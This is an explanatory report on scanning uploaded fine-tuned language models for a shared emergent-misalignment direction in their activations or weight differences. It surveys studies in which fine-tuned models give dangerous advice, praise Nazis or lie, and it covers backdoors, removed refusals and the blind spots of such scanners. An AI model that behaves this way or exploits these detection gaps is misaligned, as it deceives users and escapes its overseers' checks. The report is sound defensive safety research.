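# Scanning Uploaded Fine-Tuned Models for a Shared Misalignment Direction

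## What a hub would be scanning and what it would look for

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained machine-learning models. The largest, Hugging Face, reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of the uploads are derivatives, meaning that someone has taken a base model released by a company such as Alibaba, Meta or Google, changed it for their own purposes, and posted the result.

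In 2025 researchers found that training a language model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it misbehave on questions that have nothing to do with code. Later experiments suggested that models that develop this problem shift internally in a similar direction if they come from the same base model. A hub, or a company about to deploy somebody else's model, might therefore be able to check each model for that shift instead of questioning it at length. Nobody appears to have published such a check across a whole hub, so the evidence for and against it comes from smaller experiments.

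### The forms a derivative takes

The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new, much smaller set of examples, which changes the weights slightly. Hugging Face's guide to model description pages, *Model Cards*, lists four ways a model can be derived from a base model: as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy.

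In the simplest case, the uploader posts a complete new set of weights, in matrices of the same shape as the base model's. Anyone who has both sets can subtract the base weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference, ΔW.

An adapter is much smaller. The developer freezes a matrix W of the base model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. In the notation of *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), the update is their product times a fixed scale s, so that

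ΔW = s · B · A

This is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together hold about 330,000 numbers, against 26 million in W. The uploader posts only B and A, and the user adds them to a copy of the base model. This makes scanning easier, because ΔW is already separate from the base model's weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps part of Hugging Face, found that most generative models there rely on adapters of this sort.

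A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging, so it has more than one parent. A quantized copy stores each of a model's weights at lower precision, say 4 bits instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding changes the weights slightly, which matters to anyone who plans to subtract one model's weights from another's. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original. *Learning From the Best*, a November 2026 study of popular models, reports that the site has no single flag for quantization, so the study had to search model names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit".

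People also build these forms on top of one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models. One tree starts from an IBM Granite model and has 146 derivatives, running to five generations. The IBM model has eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen have derivatives of their own. A hub that scans a model at the bottom of such a tree is looking at the combined changes of several people.

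*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that among the most downloaded models, quantized ones accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023. Merges accounted for 1.3%. A scan that could read only full-precision weights would miss a good part of what people run.

Any shift has to be measured against a particular base model, so the amount of scanning depends on how many models are in each family. The largest family is Alibaba's Qwen. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, reports 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day over the first seven months of the year.

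### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the fault in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a coding task and the assistant returns insecure code. The user did not ask for insecure code, and the assistant does not warn them about it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied about facts.

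*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that count against the idea that bad code simply damages a model. The "secure" set pairs the same requests with sound code. The "educational" set keeps the insecure answers unchanged but alters the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on either set showed no broad misalignment in the original tests, though Dubiński and colleagues later elicited some from the educational models with prompts that resembled the training data. Betley's team reasoned that an assistant who writes insecure code for a security teacher need not be malicious, while one who slips it to an unsuspecting user probably is. On that reading, models generalize from the implied character of the code's author rather than from the code itself.

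*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) restates the original finding that misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on 8 selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance. The fine-tuned model still answered acceptably most of the time.

The contrast between insecure and educational code is less dependable than the original experiment suggests. When Nadaf repeated the training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. Harmless data can also produce misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 non-toxic exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted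 as misaligned. A hub therefore cannot assume that misaligned models come from malicious data, or that a model trained on harmless data is safe.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition strict enough to use. Fine-tuning must cause the increase in misbehaviour. Both the prompt and the bad content must fall outside the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice. The change must also be a real change in behaviour, not a loss of competence.

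### How a judge model scores it

Testing every model produces thousands of free-form answers, too many for people to read in practice, so researchers use a second language model, the judge, to score them. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, the fine-tuned model answered each of 8 questions 150 times. The judge scored each answer, alongside its question, from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and from 0 to 100 on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. For the model with unpopular tastes, 918 of the 1,200 answers were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which gives the 5.88%.

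A good judge's labels match human labels fairly well. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misalignment caused by examples in the prompt, checked its judge against human labels on 320 answers. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people labeled misaligned and cleared 99% of those they labeled acceptable.

The resulting percentages still depend heavily on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of answers from a model trained on bad legal advice and got 26.87% or 42.00%, depending only on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Judge models often give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each possible score gave 32.71% either way. On the unpopular-tastes answers, replacing one judge model with a newer one raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

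The choice of questions matters at least as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code on each of the 8 standard questions. Their alignment scores differed by 32.1 points when the question offered the model a wish and by 29.9 when it made the model ruler of the world, but by only 2.6 when a user said they were bored and 2.1 when a user had had enough of their husband. For the same pair of models, a test with only the first two questions would show an average gap of 31 points, and a test with only the last two would show a gap of about 2. So a result of 20% on one list of questions and 6% on another doesn't show that the first model is worse. In Betley's experiment, both figures describe the same kind of model.

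Some answers that the judge counts as emergent misalignment only carry over the format or style of the training data. In *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) read the flagged answers of small models that they had trained on ordinary datasets. They found replies to everyday questions written as database queries, and a model trained on fiction that answered a serious safety question in the style of a story. These are poor answers, but they don't show a change in the model's character.

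A single rate can also miss real changes. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Their insecure-code models averaged a rate of zero on the eight standard questions, but discriminatory answers had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Across all 104 fine-tunes, the standard rate tracked the overall amount of change well (a rank correlation of 0.84), so it is a usable but coarse measure. Anyone who tests a scanner has to label some models misaligned and others not, usually with a rate of this kind, so flaws in the rate also affect the scanner's measured accuracy.

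### Activations and directions

A hub can test a model's behaviour by questioning it and judging its answers, or it can examine the numbers the model computes internally. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn takes this vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. The Qwen model that Nadaf studied has 48 layers, and each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

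Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activations lie along the direction. The usual way to find one is to collect activations under two conditions that differ only in the concept, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h₁) − mean(h₀)

Here h₁ stands for activations with the concept present and h₀ for activations without it. The dot product of a new activation with v, divided by the length of v, shows how far along the direction that activation lies. Nadaf took unusual care to ensure that nothing else differed. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activations over its words had to come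 from the description of the speaker.

A direction found this way may track something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, on harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor reciting a scripted excuse. The probes classified these as deceptive between 87% and 100% of the time. A misalignment direction could fail the same way by responding to a blunt tone or a risky subject, and only a comparison with harmless fine-tunes would reveal this.

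### Three faults a scan might meet

Broad misalignment is one of several things that can be wrong with an upload, and the others call for different detectors.

Hubs hold many models whose uploaders deliberately removed their refusals, so that they comply with requests they would once have declined. Domingues and colleagues treat weakened refusal as related to emergent misalignment but distinct from it. A model without refusals does harmful things when a user asks for them, whereas a broadly misaligned model may suggest them to a user who asked how to earn some money. Uploaders are also usually less aware of broad misalignment than of removed refusals, because a developer who fine-tunes on flawed data may not know that the model's behavior has changed in other ways.

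A planted backdoor is sabotage. In the definition Gupta and colleagues use, a backdoored model performs well on the user's own data but behaves badly on specific inputs the attacker has chosen. Ordinary questions will expose the backdoor only if one of them happens to contain the trigger. A backdoor can also overlap with broad misalignment, since a trigger can switch that on as easily as a single bad act.

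The hub would be scanning for broad misalignment, but most tests of model detectors have involved backdoors. The success rates from those tests do not apply to broad misalignment, which may have no trigger, may be unintended, and may appear in only a few answers out of a hundred.

### What a hub has to work with

A hub holds the weights of every derivative on its site, as a full set or as an adapter. It usually holds the base model too, though it may have no record of which model that is. The field for naming a base model is optional, and the *Atlas* study found that fewer than 30% of all models on Hugging Face have a listed parent.

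The hub usually lacks a model's training data, so it often cannot check that data for bad examples. Uploaders can name their datasets but do not have to, and according to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The hub also does not know which cues, if any, would trigger a model's misbehaviour.

The question is whether a hub that has only a derivative and its base model, with no training data and no knowledge of triggers, can use little compute to calculate a score that is reliably higher for broadly misaligned models than for benign controls, meaning models trained from the same base by the same recipe on harmless data. The score would only need to select a group of models small enough to test properly, not prove anything about them. The size of that group depends on the false positive rate.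 At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, nearly all of them presumably harmless, a scan that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models would send about ten a day for further tests, plus some 7,500 from the existing stock. At 1%, it would send about two a day, plus about 1,500 from the existing stock.

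## How a scan of activations or weights would work

Because a change in a model's weights also changes its activations, a hub can look for a misalignment direction in either place. To scan activations, it runs the derivative and the base model on the same prompts and measures how far the derivative's activations have moved along the direction. To scan weights, it checks whether the weight change ΔW would push activations along the direction, without running either model. The hub must have the direction before it can do either scan, and it would normally have to find one for each base model, because the coordinates of one model's activations have no fixed meaning in another's.

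### Finding the direction

The direction v is a difference between two average activations, and the choice of those two groups decides what v picks up. One approach starts from a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a fault so that they can study it. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, ran each of them and its base model on the same 115 prompts, and subtracted:

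v = mean(h_organism) − mean(h_base)

This v contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. Some of that is misalignment, but some is the topic of the training data or the format of the answers. Subtracting the activations of a benign control instead, one trained on harmless answers to the same questions, takes out much of the rest:

v = mean(h_organism) − mean(h_control)

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a direction from one training dataset can also fail on a model trained on another, so a hub would do better to average the directions from several model organisms trained on different topics.

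The other approach needs only the base model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, wrote five instructions that embody a trait such as harmlessness and five that contradict it. They put each instruction in front of 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side, and took the difference between the two averages. Nadaf's contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker works in much the same way. Because v comes from the base model, it cannot contain side effects of fine-tuning. But Nadaf points out that the contrast only shows that the model represents what it has been told about the speaker, not that it would act on it.

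### Scoring a model by its activations

The hub chooses a list of prompts, a layer and a token position. It runs both models on every prompt, averages each model's activations, and calculates the projection score:

p = (mean(h_derivative) − mean(h_base)) · v / |v|

p is positive if the derivative has moved toward the misaligned side and negative if it has moved away. Nghiem and colleagues also divide by the length of the base model's average activation, because that length varied by a factor of about 80 across the models they studied. Within one family of derivatives, this rescales every score equally, so their order doesn't change.

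Harmless fine-tuning moves activations too, so p means little by itself. The hub needs scores for a set of harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. If those scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standardised score is

z = (p − μ) / σ

and the hub flags any model whose z exceeds some number K. This is the same as flagging any model whose p exceeds μ + Kσ.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of this form but applied it to changes in the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers rather than to projection scores. They took μ and σ from six harmless fine-tunes of the same model, trained on factual questions about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. To choose K, they split the six into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, set the threshold from one group, and counted how often the other group crossed it.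 They kept the smallest K for which the average false positive rate was 5% or less.

Chen and colleagues needed only six harmless models, partly because they measured up to 16 kinds of misbehaviour in each. A projection scan yields one score per model, so it needs many more models. If none of n harmless models crosses the threshold, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A hub would therefore need about 300 harmless fine-tunes of each base model to establish a rate below 1%. It could use its existing uploads, most of which are presumably harmless, but a few misaligned models might end up in the comparison set and raise the threshold.

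There is no standard choice of layer. Syed used the last one, where the two groups of activations separated best. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the middle one, where they expected the richest representations. Nghiem and colleagues tested layers by adding candidate directions to the activations while the model was writing, and picked a layer where this changed the answers a lot but left them coherent. Their method seems best suited to a misalignment scan because it favours a layer where the direction affects behaviour. A shift in the last layer may mostly reflect the model's choice of next word, because that layer is so close to the output.

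Syed and Nghiem's team both used activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. This takes one pass through the model per prompt, with no text generation. It also avoids a confound, since activations from two models' own answers would differ partly because the answers contained different words. Minder and colleagues, who wanted to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on, instead used the first five tokens of each of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. The average shift in activations on those tokens was enough to reveal the topic, even though the text was unrelated to the training data. This complicates a misalignment scan, because harmless topics can also leave a trace, such as the false facts about baking cakes that some of their test models had learned.

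The prompts should be varied, because the scan can only measure shifts that its prompts bring out. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts on technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial subjects, and no prompt mentioned the traits under study. The hub has to use the same prompts, layer, position and chat formatting for the derivative, the base model and the harmless comparison set. Otherwise p will partly measure differences in set-up.

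### Scoring a model by its weights

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each part reads the residual stream through several matrices and adds its result back through one last matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls the last matrices "writers" and the others "readers".

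Suppose that a vector m enters a writer. The base model adds W·m to the residual stream and the derivative adds (W + ΔW)·m, so fine-tuning has contributed an extra ΔW·m. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits ΔW into simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂q₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the pieces, not the standard deviation above. For each piece, the more strongly the pattern qᵢ is present in m, the more of uᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream, multiplied by σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest pieces correspond to the main behaviours a model acquired in fine-tuning.

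In a writer, each uᵢ lies in the residual stream, as v does, so the hub can compare them directly. For the k strongest pieces,

overlap = [(u₁ · v)² + … + (u_k · v)²] / |v|²

The overlap ranges from 0, when v is perpendicular to all k vectors, to 1, when v is a linear combination of them. If misalignment spans several directions, the hub can put k of them into a matrix U_a and the k strongest uᵢ into a matrix U_b, then compute the overlap of the two subspaces with Nadaf's formula, ‖U_aᵀU_b‖²/k.

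If activations have d numbers, the average overlap between k random directions and v is k/d. For k = 4 and the 5,120 numbers of Nadaf's Qwen model, that is 0.0008. A higher overlap proves little, because fine-tunes can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to misalignment. When Nadaf compared the activation shifts of several fine-tunes on a similarity index, the score expected from geometry alone was 0.014, but adapters with random weights scored 0.11. The hub should therefore standardise overlaps against harmless fine-tunes, as it does projection scores.

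A reader's output goes to the internal units of the attention or the MLP, where the coordinates mean something else. Many query matrices, which are attention readers, are square, so it is possible to compute a dot product between their output vectors and v, but the result is meaningless. A reader's input side does lie in the residual stream, but it shows what the layer has learned to respond to rather than what the layer adds.

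A scan that leaves out the readers can miss misaligned models. Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters that changed only the query and value matrices, both of which are readers. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, but ΔW is zero in all of their writers, so this scan would have nothing to compare with v.

The overlap also has no sign. Reversing both uᵢ and qᵢ leaves ΔW unchanged, so the decomposition cannot show whether fine-tuning moved a model toward v or away from it. A model fine-tuned to be safer could score as high as a misaligned one.

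Later layers can rotate and mix what earlier layers write, so the hub should compare each writer with the v measured at the same layer. A 48-layer model has 96 writers, so the hub has to combine 96 overlaps into one score, for example by standardising each one and averaging them.

For a LoRA adapter, the hub never has to build the full ΔW. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a standard shortcut. They factor the adapter's two thin matrices as B = Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A·R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and each R is a small square matrix with as many rows as the adapter's rank. Then

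ΔW = s · Q_B · (R_B · R_Aᵀ) · Q_Aᵀ

The Q matrices change directions but not lengths, so the singular values of ΔW are those of the small matrix in brackets, multiplied by s. For an adapter of rank 32, the small matrix has 1,024 entries, compared with 26 million in the full ΔW of the earlier example. Multiplying the small matrix's output-side singular vectors by Q_B gives the uᵢ. If the uploader posts full weights instead of an adapter, the hub has to decompose the large matrices, which takes more computing.

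### A worked example

Imagine a model whose activations consist of only three numbers. All the figures in this example are invented.

Researchers train a model organism on bad medical advice, and its average activation shifts from the base model's by (3, 4, 0). A benign control trained on good answers to the same questions shifts by (0, 4, 0). The second coordinate seems to reflect medical training in general, and the first reflects the bad advice. Subtracting the control's shift from the organism's gives v = (3, 0, 0), and the unit vector in that direction is v/|v| = (1, 0, 0).

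Users then upload two derivatives to the hub. The harmful one has shifted by (2, 1, 0). The harmless one, trained at length on medical exam questions, has shifted by (0.5, 5, 2), which is a much larger change (length 5.4 against 2.2). But the projection score counts only the part along v, which is 2.0 for the harmful model and 0.5 for the harmless one. If three other harmless fine-tunes score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, and the standardised scores are (2.0 − 0.4)/0.2 = 8 and (0.5 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.5. With K = 3, the hub flags only the harmful model.

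For the weight scan, suppose that all the changes are in one writer with two internal units, and that both units have an average value of 1 on the hub's prompts. Each column of ΔW is the extra vector that one unit now adds to the residual stream:

- Harmful model: (2.1, 0.7, 0) and (−0.1, 0.3, 0)
- Harmless model: (0.5, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 2)

The two columns in each pair add up to the shift given above. They are also perpendicular, so u₁ is the longer column divided by its length. This gives (0.95, 0.32, 0) for the harmful model and (0.10, 0.995, 0) for the harmless one. With k = 1, the overlaps with v are 0.95² = 0.90 and 0.10² = 0.01.

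Now suppose that the researchers had skipped the benign control and subtracted the base model from the organism. Then v = (3, 4, 0) and v/|v| = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and both scans rank the two models the wrong way round:

| | Harmful model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of total shift | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Projection, v = organism − control | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Overlap, v = organism − control | 0.90 | 0.01 |
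| Projection, v = organism − base | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Overlap, v = organism − base | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The scores in the last two rows mostly measure how much medical training each model has had, and standardising them would not fix this. If the harmless comparison set contained other medical models, those models would also score around 4, which would raise the threshold far above the harmful model's 2.0, and the hub would miss it. Without other medical models in the set, the hub would flag the harmless medical model.

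Small changes to the example also show where the two scans give different results. Flipping the sign of every number in the harmful model's ΔW moves the model away from misalignment and changes its projection onto the original v to −2.0, but its overlap stays at 0.90. If instead the harmful model's first unit is inactive on the hub's prompts, the shift shrinks to (−0.1, 0.3, 0). The projection score of −0.1 looks harmless, but the overlap is again 0.90. Nadaf's experiments on a real model likewise suggest that activations and weights can carry different signals.

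### Choosing the harmless models

Petrowitsch and colleagues criticise earlier methods for comparing a suspect model mainly with its base, because a method that only detects fine-tuning would also pass that test. For each backdoored model they built, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Nghiem and colleagues built similar controls for a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to every prompt, then trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in the answers. Syed trained a control on secure code. The six factual datasets that Chen and colleagues used are weaker controls because they differ from the harmful data in topic as well as in harmfulness.

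Without an upload's training data or recipe, a hub cannot match controls to it this closely. It can only choose controls that cover a wide range of topics, adapter ranks and training lengths. A harmless model unlike any of these controls could still get a high score, and the hub would have to test the model's behaviour to find out that it was harmless.

### Scans without a known direction

Everything so far matches a derivative against a direction that the hub already has. A hub could instead train a classifier on general statistics of ΔW. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for backdoors. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they calculated five numbers:

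- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the largest singular value's share of the total, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few singular values dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme

They standardised the resulting 20 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If the scores of the harmless and backdoored validation models didn't overlap, they set the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the two groups.

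This design doesn't need v, and it can use readers as well as writers. It needs labelled examples, and the team trained 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model to develop the classifier. They expected backdoors to stand out because a backdoor often ties a trigger to a simple response, which concentrates the change in a few singular vectors. Broad misalignment may not be concentrated in that way, so a hub would have to train a new classifier on misaligned organisms and their controls. Nghiem and colleagues combine a classifier with known directions. They project the activation shift onto directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and train a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven projections.

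A third design examines ΔW without assuming a particular fault. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest uᵢ from each writer, record how closely activations align with each one on ordinary traffic, and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range. This method monitors a model in use, one input at a time, but a hub needs a score for the whole model. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead pass each uᵢ through the base model's output layer to score every token in the vocabulary, then list the highest-scoring tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of at least one list.

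A person or another language model then has to interpret the lists. No particular word indicates broad misalignment, and a list of investment terms could come from a model that gives reckless financial advice or from one that gives sound advice. The lists would probably be more useful to a hub for investigating models that another scan had already flagged.

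## Experiments on whether misaligned fine-tunes share a direction

A hub can rely on one stored direction per base model only if different kinds of bad training data push that model the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that they do in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In their main experiment, as summarised by Nadaf, they took a misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Nadaf later studied, and calculated a misalignment direction from its activations at layer 24. Removing that direction at every layer while the model wrote its answers cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other bad data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Removing it from the adapter's weight update, rather than from the activations, lowered the first model's rate only to 13%.

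Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation h that lies along it. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The opposite test, steering, adds a multiple of v̂ to the activations of a healthy model. If removing the direction reduces misbehaviour and adding it produces misbehaviour, the direction influences behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

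### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the shared structure in the original model, before any fine-tuning on bad data, by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers. The experiment used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four strongest directions for each domain, which span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two domains' subspaces was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random subspaces. The model seems to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way.

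The figure of 657 is less impressive than it looks, because chance overlap is very low in a space this large. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across the four domains, at 0.801. Nadaf therefore checked whether the persona subspace was just a style subspace, and found that about 82% of it lies outside the style subspace. The persona subspace does resemble the model's "assistant direction", which separates the default assistant character from other characters (average cosine 0.565). A harmless role-play model might shift along the persona subspace for that reason alone, but Nadaf did not test one.

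### Removing it and adding it

To test whether misalignment needs this subspace to form, Nadaf trained the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf stopped removing it before testing, so the results reflect the trained weights. After ordinary training, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. After training with the subspace removed, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned, compared with 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed instead.

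This result has a large confound. The protected model also failed to learn the narrow task, with bad answers to financial questions falling from 90.2% to zero. The removal may just have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. The random control was also weak, since a random subspace carries much less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for that activity.

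A similar experiment on a larger model partly answers the objection. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied LoRA training on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. By Nadaf's account, removing a persona direction throughout training cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction cut them only to 4.4%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. So it seems possible to block some of the broad misalignment without blocking the coding skill, though the misalignment rate was low even without the intervention.

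In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to block misalignment by penalising a chosen set of misalignment features at layer 20 during training. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with the base model's during generation removed it again. The returning misalignment therefore still passed through layer 20, probably along directions the penalty had missed. A direction that a hub took from briefly trained model organisms might likewise miss part of the shift in a model trained for longer.

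A hub scans finished models, so removal after training is the more relevant test. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%. Soligo's team had cut misalignment in their model by about three quarters, from 17% to 4%, by removing a single direction at layer 24 alone. The two experiments used different fine-tunes, but the obvious difference in method is that Soligo's team took their direction from a misaligned model, while Nadaf took the subspace from the base model. A hub would probably do better with directions from model organisms than with directions from the base model alone.

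Nadaf also steered the untouched model by adding the leading persona direction at the same three layers, in doses from 10% to 30% of the usual length of an activation. As the dose increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. At a dose of 50%, fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent.

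Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered with a vector much closer to what a scan would measure. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran each fine-tuned model and its base on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding three times this average to the base model's activations made all six base models they tried produce harmful answers. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 2.2% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

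These results are weaker evidence about broad misalignment than they appear. Every StrongREJECT prompt asks for something harmful, so a high score may only mean that the model has stopped refusing. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried the same benchmark on models with emergent misalignment and saw no strong signal, because such models mostly misbehave on harmless questions. The results also depend on the strength of the steering. In Cao's tests on Qwen3.5-27B, steering with the vector at its natural size produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time, and steering at 2.5 times that size raised the rate to 37%.

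In Cao's data, the Llama model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts, fewer than its base model did. But amplifying the shift in its activations produced harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts. This matters for false alarms because a scan could flag such a model even though its answers on that benchmark look fine.

### Do separately trained models move the same way?

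Nadaf's measurement most directly relevant to a scan compares three published misaligned models, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After removing a common component, Nadaf measured how similar the models' activation shifts were. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers.

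The agreement is strong, but random adapters are untrained. Three models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice might also resemble one another because all three had learned to give advice, and Nadaf did not compare such models. The three bad datasets also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer in ordinary prose.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested how the form of the training data affects the direction. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3.1, and compared them layer by layer. They also rewrote some of the datasets so that the same bad content appeared as code. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each pair of directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

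| Base model | Training datasets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

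Misalignment directions from advice and chat datasets are about as similar to each other as the earlier studies found. The similarity mostly disappears between advice and code, and just rewriting the medical advice as code reduced it to 0.46. When the same team removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the model's misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment to 1.30%.

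This doesn't contradict Nadaf's 0.90, because Nadaf's three models were all trained on advice. The 657-fold overlap did include code, but it measured descriptions of speakers in the untouched model, not the effects of training on code. Together, the two studies suggest that bad advice produces a common direction within one base model, and that insecure code, the dataset that started this research, often produces a different one.

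Averaging the two directions would lose some of the signal. If two directions of equal length have a cosine of −0.04, their average has a cosine of only about 0.69 with each. A hub could instead score each model on both directions and flag it if either score is high, but the second score would add another chance of flagging a harmless model.

The effects of training on insecure code also depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With a rank-32 LoRA adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. In their original measurement, LoRA training moved the model's activations toward the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

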